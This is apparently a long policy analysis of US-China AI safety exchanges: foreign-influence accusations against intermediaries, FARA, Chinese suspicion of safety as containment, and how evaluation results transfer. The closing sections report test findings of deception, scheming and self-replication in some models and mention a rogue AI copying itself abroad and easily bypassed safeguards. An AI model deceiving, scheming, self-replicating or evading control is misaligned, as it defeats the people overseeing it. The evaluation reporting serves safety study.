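Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too. Within five months Bessent was leading the American side of an official AI dialogue with China. This didn't quite contradict his earlier objection, which was to foreigners advising on American regulation, not to talks between governments. But by November he wanted to exchange good practice with China on testing models, which is close to the cooperation Xue had recommended.

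Neither the Safe AI Forum nor Concordia AI appears in these accounts of the panel, but Tegmark, Xue and Zeng had all signed statements at the International Dialogues, and Xue spoke at Concordia AI's forum three months after the panel. Anyone who thinks the professors took part in the panel on Beijing's behalf has a reason to be suspicious of those meetings as well.

The suspicion has some basis. Xue advises the State Council and chairs an expert committee under the science ministry. Someone in those posts knows the government's positions and is unlikely to contradict them before a foreign legislature, whether or not anyone tells him what to say.

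### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

On 18 May, less than three weeks after the panel, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed version of the accusation, Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Lyman argues that foreign interests are helping to turn Americans against AI data centres. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed banning new data centres until Congress regulates AI.

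Lyman describes three sources of influence. Chinese and Russian state media publish stories in English about the strain American data centres put on electricity supplies. A group of American nonprofits, funded mainly by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in Shanghai, campaigns against data centres and chip export controls. European billionaires fund American advocacy groups, some of which signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a moratorium on data centres.

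His best point is about Chinese state media, which he says warn Americans about the costs of data centres while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy bills of its own. This is good evidence that the outlets are hypocritical, and probably that they want the American projects to fail, but it doesn't show that they changed many minds. Domino Theory, a news site that reviewed the report, cites the technology scholar Samm Sacks, who thinks Chinese media are probably exploiting arguments that already exist in the United States.

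The case against the two professors is weaker. Lyman writes that they had spent years "executing Chinese state media's English-language playbook" on the policy debates that the moratorium addresses. He cites their articles and interviews in China Daily, Global Times and the broadcaster CGTN, but the ones he describes are about AI ethics, global governance and chip controls, not data centres. Sanders also introduced his bill a month before the panel, so nothing the professors said there can have prompted it.

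Lyman also writes that Xue attacked American chip controls on CGTN less than three months before the panel, but by his own account the interview aired in February 2025, 14 months before it. He later quotes Xue as calling the controls "counterproductive", although he had earlier attributed that word to CGTN's summary of the interview. He also claims that Xue repeated this position to the Senate audience, but the account in Broadband Breakfast doesn't mention export controls.

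The institute has a stake in the subject. It says it has spent two years arguing that American leadership in computing infrastructure is essential to national security, and it exists to promote policies that support Bitcoin, whose miners run large data centres. Lyman was Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury, and before that he ran public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company. He discloses all of this except the Bitcoin miners' stake. These ties don't make his evidence false, but he is likely to take the worst view of anyone who wants AI to slow down.

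Lyman never mentions the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI. He accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate about safe AI development, and says that until then Americans should keep foreign influence out of the debate. He leaves it to the authorities to determine whether the three sources of influence he describes coordinate.

### Criticism that names the organisations

Little published criticism names the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI. Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October 2026 was an obvious occasion for such criticism, since the delegation discussed an international slowdown. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Trump had a month earlier called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Yet Maxwell quotes no critic when summarising Politico's story about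 the visit.

Committees in the House of Representatives have been looking elsewhere:

- June 2026. Three Republican chairmen on the energy committee asked the FBI and Trump's science advisers about foreign campaigns against data centres. House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute as a source.
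- September 2026. Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the tax authorities to investigate China-linked money in the same fight, as reported by Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*.
- November 2026. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) dealt with American companies' use of Chinese AI models. None of its five main findings is about safety exchanges.

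That last document does have an annex a critic could use, titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", about the Chinese developer and the army's cyber branch. Two of Zhipu's leading figures, Zhang Peng and Tang Jie, have signed statements at the International Dialogues. A link between the company and the army would not show that the Forum works for Beijing, but it would raise a fair question about how the organisers vet participants, and they have not published their criteria.

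Accusations against similar groups show what form the charge might take. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, organised unpublicised meetings in Geneva between American AI companies and Chinese experts. After the *Financial Times* revealed the meetings, The Virginia Star, a conservative news site, ran the story under the headline *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). The group's founder, Salman Shaikh, said he had wanted to bring the two sides together to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI models used across the world.

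The other case involves GovAI, the British research organisation where Heide used to work and Tse has been an affiliate. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. He objected that it had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied lawmakers and officials, and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Cruz was worried about Europeans bringing heavy regulation to America, and his complaint had nothing to do with China. GovAI said it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

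Neither the Safe AI Forum nor Concordia AI seems to have published a direct answer to the charge that it serves Beijing, perhaps because few people have put the charge to them. Tse and Ng have described what they discussed in America, but that isn't a defence of their independence.

### What American law would require

The law that Cruz invoked is the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, known as FARA. It doesn't ban anyone from working for a foreign government. It makes foreign agents register with the Justice Department and disclose whom they work for, what they do and how much they receive. A person or organisation is a foreign agent if two conditions hold:

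- Relationship. They act at the order or request of a "foreign principal", or under its direction or control. The instruction can also come through someone whose activities the principal controls or largely pays for.
- Activity. They do certain things for the principal inside the United States, such as trying to change American policy or public opinion about it, handling the principal's publicity, raising or spending money for it, or representing it before American officials.

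Sharing a foreign government's opinion satisfies neither condition. The hardest word to apply is "request", which a federal appeals court considered in a 1982 case about an Irish-American fundraising group. The judges placed a request between a command and a plea, and thought it mattered whether the principal had asked particular people for particular actions. If a Chinese ministry asked Tse to tell OpenAI's staff that China was ready to slow down, that could well count as a request, but a general hope in Beijing that foreigners will hear good things about Chinese AI would not.

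A foreign principal can be any organisation based abroad, not just a government, which is how Cruz could aim the law at a British nonprofit. Concordia AI is based in Beijing, so its staff might in theory have to register for lobbying Congress about Concordia AI's own ideas. Their registration would show only that a foreign organisation had lobbied in America. To prove the critics' charge, someone would have to show that the Chinese government or the Communist Party was the principal.

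Academic and scientific work is also exempt, but the exemption does not cover political activity. A briefing on Chinese safety research probably qualifies. A conversation about whether the United States should slow its AI development is a less clear case, and the answer might depend on whether the visitors were trying to change policy or just answering questions.

The law is an even worse fit for the Safe AI Forum. It is an American charity, and its five dialogues took place in England, China and Italy. Prosecutors would need evidence that a Chinese institution, perhaps one of the Forum's government-backed hosts, had asked the Forum to influence policy and that it had then done so in the United States, since organising a meeting together in Shanghai is not enough.

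A separate criminal statute covers people who agree to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without telling the attorney general. A request from the government is not enough, so this statute would be even harder to apply.

No public evidence shows that either organisation meets these tests on Beijing's behalf. The lack of a prosecution is only weak evidence that they don't, because in February 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under either law only for conduct that resembles traditional espionage. Lyman complains that nobody in the Singham network has faced a FARA charge, even though several congressional committees have investigated it.

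Some evidence also suggests that the intermediaries do not serve Beijing. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown that would include China. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". If Beijing wanted Concordia AI to promote a joint slowdown in America that October, these attacks made that harder. But this is only modest evidence, since the essay also called for keeping the chip controls, and Beijing may have objected mainly to those.

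### Whether they make China look safer than it is

The charge doesn't depend on any secret instruction, because Chinese institutions decide what foreign visitors see and have an interest in making a good impression. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a tour of Chinese AI companies by American and British experts in May 2026. Afterwards, The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source from the trip who called it "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models overseas. The article suggests that the companies may have included the visitors in their marketing plans. Neither intermediary organized that trip, but a scientist at a dialogue in Shanghai is in much the same position as those visitors.

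An intermediary may also choose evidence that is too favorable to China. Tse argued in *Time* that China takes AI safety seriously and that Americans should therefore do the same. Someone who reads only the headline could conclude that China shares American researchers' fears and would accept limits if America did. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that AI safety experts too often assume China has the same concerns. He says Chinese companies think self-improving AI is still a long way off, and Chinese officials worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and social unrest. He asks why they would agree to slow down if they don't believe a crisis is near.

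If Chan is right, the United States would lose ground and gain nothing by limiting its own companies in the hope that China would do the same. Chinese officials' dismissive reaction in Geneva in 2024 fits his view.

Other researchers have found more concern than this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw "mounting evidence" in research papers, public statements and government documents that China shares Western worries about extreme risks. Carnegie co-hosted a workshop with Concordia AI in 2025, so it isn't a complete outsider, but its analysts worked from Chinese documents that others can check. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China takes a middle position in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

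These views can be reconciled, because a government can take cyberattacks and biological misuse seriously, do real work on both, and still see no reason to slow its own companies down. Tse's claim that China takes safety seriously is defensible, but it does not mean that China will agree to restraint.

Concordia AI's publications don't look like the work of an organisation trying to hide China's weaknesses. Its staff have criticised Chinese companies' safety disclosures and found it easier to bypass the safeguards of Chinese models than those of Claude or GPT. In late September 2026, Concordia AI asked in its newsletter whether it was safe for China to keep publishing its best models openly. A propagandist might include some criticism to seem credible, but these findings are central to the dispute.

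Critics also claim that a rosy picture of China weakens Western policy. There was little sign of this in 2026. The United States tightened access to advanced chips in November, and Trump rejected calls to slow AI down. Washington did open an official dialogue, but former American officials defended it as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

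This dispute also rests on a disagreement about values, which better information about China would not settle. Tse wants America to regulate its AI developers more, and he uses China's example to argue for it. Readers who think regulation would make America lose its lead will see his article as harmful even if every fact in it is correct, while those who think unregulated AI is the greater danger will see it as helpful.

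The Sanders panel, which American critics saw as a Chinese intrusion, also helped to spread Western ideas about AI risk in China. Several Chinese sites afterwards carried a commentary that stressed Sanders's fears about human extinction and the idea of a treaty like those of the Cold War, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*.

### The Western donors

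The third charge predates the panel. In October 2023, the Semafor article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several new policy groups had ties to effective altruism. Much of their money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. Matsakis thought there were good arguments against making catastrophe the main focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers should also hear from people outside this "bubble".

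She doesn't mention the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI, but the groups she names include IAPS, which surveyed China's AI safety institutions and published Heide's advice to organisers of dialogues. Oliver Guest, one of Heide's co-authors, later co-wrote the history of CnAISDA. So the same small circle produces much of the English-language research on these exchanges and also advises the people who run them. The research isn't necessarily wrong, but agreement within this circle is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

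Donors could influence what the exchanges cover without interfering in any single meeting. Guest and colleagues wrote mainly for dialogues about "catastrophic or even existential risks" from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Someone who worries more about surveillance, censorship or lost jobs could reasonably say that this focus reflects the donors' priorities. It also leaves out many of the dangers that, according to Chan, Chinese officials care about most. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the safety movement's solutions always meant more government control. He thought the real danger was an Orwellian state.

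The donor charge is hard to reconcile with the charge of working for Beijing. Some of the groups in Matsakis's article wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, a policy Chinese officials strongly oppose. Lyman doesn't connect the two charges in his report. He names two billionaires, the Swiss Hansjörg Wyss and the British Alan Parker, and criticises their foundations mostly over environmental and political causes. He doesn't mention Open Philanthropy.

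Catastrophe is also a natural subject for scientists from both countries, whoever pays for the meeting, because governments that disagree about censorship and privacy can still both want to stop a terrorist from making a pathogen. The two organisations do discuss other subjects. When the Safe AI Forum's staff visited Tsinghua in March 2026, one of the talks was about regulating AI that imitates people, which concerns Chinese regulators much more than effective altruists.

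## The charge in China that AI safety exchanges serve containment

Many people in China suspect that the AI safety agenda serves Washington. They fear it will help the United States contain China, that is, slow its rise by cutting off its access to technology, above all the advanced chips used to train AI models. Some Americans have the opposite suspicion, that the professors and organisations in these exchanges speak for Beijing.

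### Why safety can look like another export control

US administrations have cited national security to justify export controls and blacklists of Chinese companies. Catherine Thorbecke writes in her Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* that Chinese officials fear Washington will use AI safety in the same way. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, but he also objected to stretching the idea of national security too far. Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, was blunter in a September essay, translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He accused "certain countries" of using blacklists, technology controls and closed-source models to keep others from importing advanced technology "in the name of" protecting national security.

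A joint slowdown would worry Chinese officials most, because China would lose more from it than the United States. If both countries stopped training more capable models for a year while the United States kept its chip controls, American companies would still have the better models at the end, and they could have spent the year buying chips that Chinese companies can't get. China would have given up a year of catching up. Someone familiar with Chinese regulators' thinking told the *Financial Times* that strict controls would not serve the national interest now, because China is still behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in The Korea Times, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like if the United States restricted China's computing power at the same time.

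This reasoning is sound for a slowdown, but it doesn't apply to every safety measure. If the two countries agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, or to screen orders for dangerous DNA, the gap between their models would stay the same.

Chinese critics can also point out that others have often drawn up the rules without China. Geopolitechs notes that the American government did not invite China to a meeting of AI safety institutes it held in San Francisco in 2024.

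### Yuyuan Tantian's warning

On 30 August 2026, while the two governments were preparing to restart their dialogue, the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian published a long attack on Anthropic titled *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026). Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent channel for official policy thinking.

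Much of the post is about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. China's industry ministry had warned that the tool sent user data to remote servers without consent, and developers had complained that it acted without asking permission. The post then discusses Anthropic's spending on lobbying and argues that a company that helps decide which models are dangerous will always judge its competitors' models unsafe. It concludes that the "control" Washington wants to discuss would make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define.

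They set two conditions for serious talks. The two countries would have to agree on what separates a real security threat from ordinary competition. The United States would also have to show that its rules bind its own companies, for instance by making them disclose how they identify users and accept outside audits.

The first condition is reasonable, because even the scientists' red lines are vague, and whoever interprets them has power over the other side's companies. The second could let Beijing put off talks indefinitely, since no government can prove that its rules work perfectly. But the New York round began about three weeks later, so the conditions were probably an opening position.

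The post also concedes that the two countries could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause severe damage. The same account later published a proposed agenda for the official dialogue, drawing on conversations with Track II participants. Its writers evidently object more to American control of the agenda than to safety exchanges.

### The reaction to Amodei's essay

Two weeks later, Dario Amodei gave the sceptics better evidence than Yuyuan Tantian had. His essay of 12 September called for a slowdown that included China, but it also proposed ways to hold China back. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect the parameters of American models from theft, and stop Chinese companies from "distilling" those models, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs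 driven by commercial interests* quotes him as writing that, if America did this well, it would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly".

Chinese critics could therefore respond to an openly stated aim. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The two goals are compatible from Amodei's perspective, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them, but from the Chinese side, the essay proposes that China fall further behind before negotiating. A Global Times editorial described the plan in much the same way, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*.

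Anthropic had already drawn criticism in the Chinese press in May with a policy paper that described two scenarios for 2028, one with the United States 12 to 24 months ahead of China. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected that the company had recommended tougher measures against China when it could have called for dialogue.

Much of the criticism after the September essay was about money. China Daily's editorial writers called the American companies' support for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Liu Shaoshan, a roboticist in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, told Global Times that companies gain importance and a higher valuation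 by presenting AI as more dangerous than it is. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had noted that Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it called for a pause.

Anthropic stands to gain if rules hold back cheaper Chinese models, and some American investors have made the same accusation. But the company's motives don't show whether the danger is real. Chen Yixin, who shares the critics' view of American controls, warned in an essay that some organisations can now use AI to find security flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking.

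The foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering on 14 September but did not reject safety cooperation. CGTN's *China calls for global AI governance framework amid rapid advances* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson asked the next day for a balanced approach and broad international cooperation. Two weeks later the ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI. China Daily's editorial had also supported cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone.

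### Xiao Qian's disappointment

The most important reaction for the intermediaries came from Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and deputy director of its security centre. Her institute takes part in unofficial talks with Americans. In a *Financial Times* report that the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues describe her as deeply worried and disappointed. She said that Chinese AI safety experts wanted to manage advanced risks together with the United States, but that the essay suggested there was less room for this than they had expected. She also thought Amodei had made cooperation harder by tying the subject to national security.

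Xiao also told Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions partly to protect his company's competitive advantage. Her two interviews are consistent, though each newspaper chose the part that suited its story. She is hard to dismiss as a nationalist critic of safety work, because nine days before the essay appeared she had argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

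That article already described mistrust spreading into safety itself. In the Chinese version published by Tsinghua CISS, she noted that Washington was considering extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that Alibaba had banned Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database classed flaws in it as a planted backdoor. She feared that such measures could escalate and wreck the official dialogue. People like Xiao have to persuade Chinese colleagues that Western safety experts are sincere, and an essay like Amodei's makes this harder even if no intermediary was involved in it.

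### Whether the risks are foreign

Another complaint is that the agenda itself comes from the West. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. People who trust the government to do this will find stories about unstoppable AI far-fetched. Their confidence might be misplaced if the system had already copied itself to servers abroad.

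Chinese companies have little commercial reason to take up AI safety either. An investor in two Chinese model developers told Olcott and colleagues that safety hardly comes up in investors' meetings. An executive at a Chinese AI company said that developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot generally expect the Americans to reach artificial general intelligence first, and think whoever does will have to deal with the ethical questions.

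ChinaTalk's article traces the earnestness of the American debate partly to effective altruism. According to the article, political analysts in Beijing struggle to believe that Americans hold these convictions sincerely, so they look for the real motive in company accounts and opinion polls. The suspicion has some basis. Some of the Washington policy groups with ties to effective altruism promote AI safety and have also supported tighter limits on chip sales to China, which Chinese critics can cite as evidence that safety work serves containment.

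Engineers are turning against the American companies too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI, and that letting Anthropic control it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. His post spread widely, and ChinaTalk found the comments overwhelmingly supportive. Safety exchanges need engineers' cooperation most, because engineers build the models.

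But Chinese experts also have some evidence of their own for these dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025, probably in the study to which Concordia AI's staff contributed. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*, found that the laboratory's concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories, including early signs of deception and self-replication. Clark co-founded Anthropic, the company that Chinese critics accuse of inventing these dangers. Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, also leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

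Some people in China also take Western safety material seriously. AI Frontiers reports that in January 2026 AI Era, an influential WeChat account, faithfully and seriously summarised an earlier Amodei essay on AI risk. Lingua Sinica describes a Chinese company where a developer's team drew on the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, for its own safety rules. The vocabulary and many of the tests are Western, but Chinese engineers use them because their own systems have the same problems.

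### What the suspicion costs the intermediaries

Yuyuan Tantian's post doesn't mention Concordia AI or the International Dialogues, and neither does Global Times' article on Amodei. A critic who did read the dialogues' consensus statements, though, would find several requests that could work against China:

- Market access. The Beijing signatories wanted countries to sell AI globally only if an international audit approved their rules. If Western governments dominated the auditing body, they could use it to keep Chinese models out.
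- Chips. The Venice signatories suggested that mechanisms inside AI chips could help check whether countries keep their promises. American companies design many of the leading chips, so Chinese officials might see such a mechanism as an American device in their data centres.
- Early access. The London signatories wanted trusted defenders to get powerful models first. Chinese officials already ask why Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from China, Bloomberg reports, and American companies would probably not count many Chinese organisations as trusted.

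There are good safety reasons for all three, and Chinese scientists signed the texts. In Beijing they were a majority of the signatories, so foreigners did not impose the red lines on them. Even so, a Chinese expert who signs takes a risk that a Western colleague doesn't, because the signature can look like acceptance of a foreign plan if relations worsen. Fu Ying, who made her career in the foreign ministry, can probably answer that charge more easily than a young researcher could.

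Concordia AI faces a different problem, because its platform relies mostly on Western benchmarks and American models scored best on safeguards. These results make Concordia more credible in Washington but are awkward in China, where state-linked writers describe Claude as a spying tool. The results and the accusation could both be true, since a model can refuse dangerous requests while the software around it collects too much data.

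Concordia AI therefore has to show that its work is useful in China. Its strongest argument is that the tests reveal weaknesses Chinese companies need to fix anyway. Thorbecke cites Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year. A Chinese regulator could use that figure without accepting any particular view about human extinction.

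State backing gives both organisations some protection from this charge. They have held meetings with government-backed hosts, and senior officials have received the dialogues' scientists. In November 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed the founder of another group, AI Safety Connect, who said that China had a major role in setting global safety standards (*Expert*, 2026). It's hard to believe Beijing would help in this way if it thought the meetings themselves were a containment plot. But it may value them partly for prestige, and it could withdraw its support. That support also makes American critics suspicious, so an intermediary that distances itself from Chinese institutions to reassure Washington would lose some of its protection in China.

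### How they adapt their wording

One way to answer the suspicion is to present safety as something that helps China develop, as Chinese officials themselves do. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. Tse used the comparison in his article for *Time* and wrote that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition for speed. He was writing for Americans, so the article is only indirect evidence of how Concordia AI talks about safety in China.

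Its Chinese partners also pair safety with development in their work. Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law" requires safety to keep pace with capability, without requiring capability to wait. The China AI Safety and Development Association has both goals in its name. An engineer can work on deception or self-replication under either heading without having to argue that AI should slow down.

Tse also says, in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that experts in both countries largely agree on the risks and differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". This position is useful for an intermediary because it lets Chinese participants discuss loss of control without adopting the American ranking of dangers. It may also understate the disagreement, because a government that considers loss of control unlikely will spend less on preventing it.

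Changing the topics probably helps more than changing the wording. One example is the London dialogue's focus on criminals and terrorists. Olcott and colleagues report that participants in unofficial talks also saw promise in shared ways to evaluate models, reporting of malicious use, and official early-warning channels. None of these would require China to stop catching up. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel the following week, although people familiar with the discussions had seen no sign that a participant's proposal to the Trump administration was gaining support.

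A slowdown is harder to present in this way. Concordia AI's delegation raised the possibility of one in America only a month after the dispute over Amodei's essay, and Chinese officials would presumably want to know what would happen to the chip controls. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment think Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. If it refuses, intermediaries can still argue that some safety work is worth doing under the controls, but they will struggle to persuade Beijing that a slowdown is fair.

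## What an intermediary can pass on about testing AI models

Some participants in the unofficial talks want China and Western countries to share ways of evaluating models, since neither side would have to slow down AI development to do so. Sharing could range from recommending a public test to letting foreigners examine an unreleased model. An intermediary can help a lot with some kinds of sharing but hardly at all with others.

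Testing an AI model has eight parts. Testers choose which risks to look for and set thresholds, the levels at which an ability becomes too dangerous. They take questions from published benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that anyone can use) or write their own and keep them private, so that developers can't train a model on the answers. They also need software to run the tests, rules for scoring the answers, skill at elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities), and access to the model, ideally before its release. The eighth part is the results the tests produce.

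Two publications provide much of the evidence on which parts of AI testing an intermediary can pass on. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports Chinese researchers' tests of 18 models, run partly with British software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses the risks of cooperating on different kinds of safety research.

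| Part of testing | Can an intermediary carry it? | Whose consent does it need? | Known case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk categories and thresholds | Yes, by translating and explaining them | Nobody's to explain them, but developers or regulators must agree to use them | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework similar to those of Western developers |
| Published benchmarks | Yes, though testers can find them without help | Nobody's, beyond the terms of the licence | Shanghai AI Lab used CyBench and LAB-Bench |
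| Open test software | Yes, though testers can download it without help | Nobody's, beyond the terms of the licence | Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, from the UK institute |
| Scoring rules | Yes, if the testers write them down | The testers', if they have not published the rules | Shanghai AI Lab published how many attempts it allowed |
| Private test questions | Rarely, because a leak makes them useless | The owner's, and perhaps a government's if they concern weapons | Bucknall and colleagues cite only an early demonstration of a way to protect test data |
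| Elicitation know-how | The amount of effort, yes, but rarely the techniques | The testers' and their employer's, and perhaps a government's | None known between China and the West |
| Results | Yes, but they mean little without the scoring rules | The testers', if they have not published the results | Concordia AI publishes scores for Chinese and American models |
| Access to unreleased models | No, it can only introduce people who might agree | The developer's, and perhaps both governments' | The UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, but no known case includes a Chinese institute |

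Published material hardly needs an intermediary. When IAPS surveyed Chinese institutions, Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass platform already included two safety tests by other groups: TruthfulQA, which checks whether models give true answers, and Adversarial GLUE, which measures how well they withstand attempts to confuse them. Chinese tests also reach the West directly. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written in English, presents a set of frontier risk tests from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing.

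Intermediaries are more useful for explaining what Chinese testers mean by safety. The standards committee TC260 mentioned AI deception and biological weapons in an early draft of a standard for testing generative AI. According to IAPS, the first draft of the more authoritative national version left out these long-term risks. A foreigner who read only the early draft could easily conclude that Chinese companies would soon have to test for these risks.

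The law can also limit what a tester agrees to share. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. The list doesn't forbid noncommercial contact, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, but its limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI. An American tester might therefore hesitate to explain a test to the academy's staff, and an intermediary can't authorise the tester to do so.

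### Why a score needs its scoring rules

An intermediary can easily mislead by passing on a test score without saying how many attempts the model was allowed. Suppose that laboratories in London and Shanghai test the same model on 100 practice break-ins, and that the model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt. The London laboratory allows one attempt at each task and reports a score of about 10 out of 100. The Shanghai laboratory allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. All ten attempts fail only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so the Shanghai laboratory reports a score of about 65.

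Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but anyone who saw only the two numbers would think one laboratory had. If both countries had agreed on a threshold of 40, the laboratories would also disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

The better rule depends on what the testers want to know. An attacker who can keep trying without anyone noticing needs to succeed only once, so 65 is the better guide to that danger. If the attacker gets only one chance, 10 is the better guide.

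If two laboratories allow a model different numbers of attempts at each task, nobody can convert one laboratory's score into the other's without seeing the results for each task. For example, a model that always solved the same ten of 100 tasks and always failed the rest would score 10 at both laboratories, however many attempts they allowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann 2026) recommends that testers record the version of the system, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the definition of success, and that they state the assumptions that connect a result to a real risk. An intermediary could use this list to check a score before passing it on.

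### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Britain's Inspect software

Inspect is an open-source program from Britain's AI Security Institute. It gives a model a series of tasks, lets it use tools inside an isolated environment, and keeps a detailed log. The Shanghai researchers used it for hacking exercises, biology questions and general tasks for AI agents, which are systems that can act by using tools. They used OpenCompass for coding, mathematics and general knowledge, and built their own agent for PACEBench, a harder set of cyberattack tests.

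The researchers chose models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight models. The researchers tested the seven risks in the framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, and sorted the models into its green, yellow and red zones:

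- Cyberattacks. Every model was in the green zone.
- Biological and chemical risks. The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.
- Persuasion and manipulation. Most models were in the yellow zone.
- Deception and scheming. Most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.
- AI research without human control. Every model was in the green zone.
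- Self-replication. Most models were in the green zone, but several, notably Alibaba's Qwen models, were in the yellow zone.
- Collusion between AI systems. The researchers did not assign a zone.

The practice break-ins came from CyBench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 25 percent of them, just ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models, which each solved 22.5 percent. The researchers proposed a yellow line at 40 percent. Concordia AI's monitoring platform later recorded a top CyBench score of 40, but that score would reach the laboratory's yellow line only if both teams had run the benchmark the same way.

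Results were very different on PACEBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 and DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring open-weight model, scored 13.3. Someone could accurately quote the same report's CyBench results to argue that Chinese models had caught up, or its PACEBench results to show a large American lead.

The two benchmarks also had different scoring rules. On CyBench, each model had one run per task and could submit up to three answers. On PACEBench, it had up to five runs and needed only one success. A PACEBench score of 41.7 therefore can't be compared directly with a CyBench score of 25. Even with five runs, no model completed PACEBench's longest task, a chain of attacks in which each break-in makes the next one possible.

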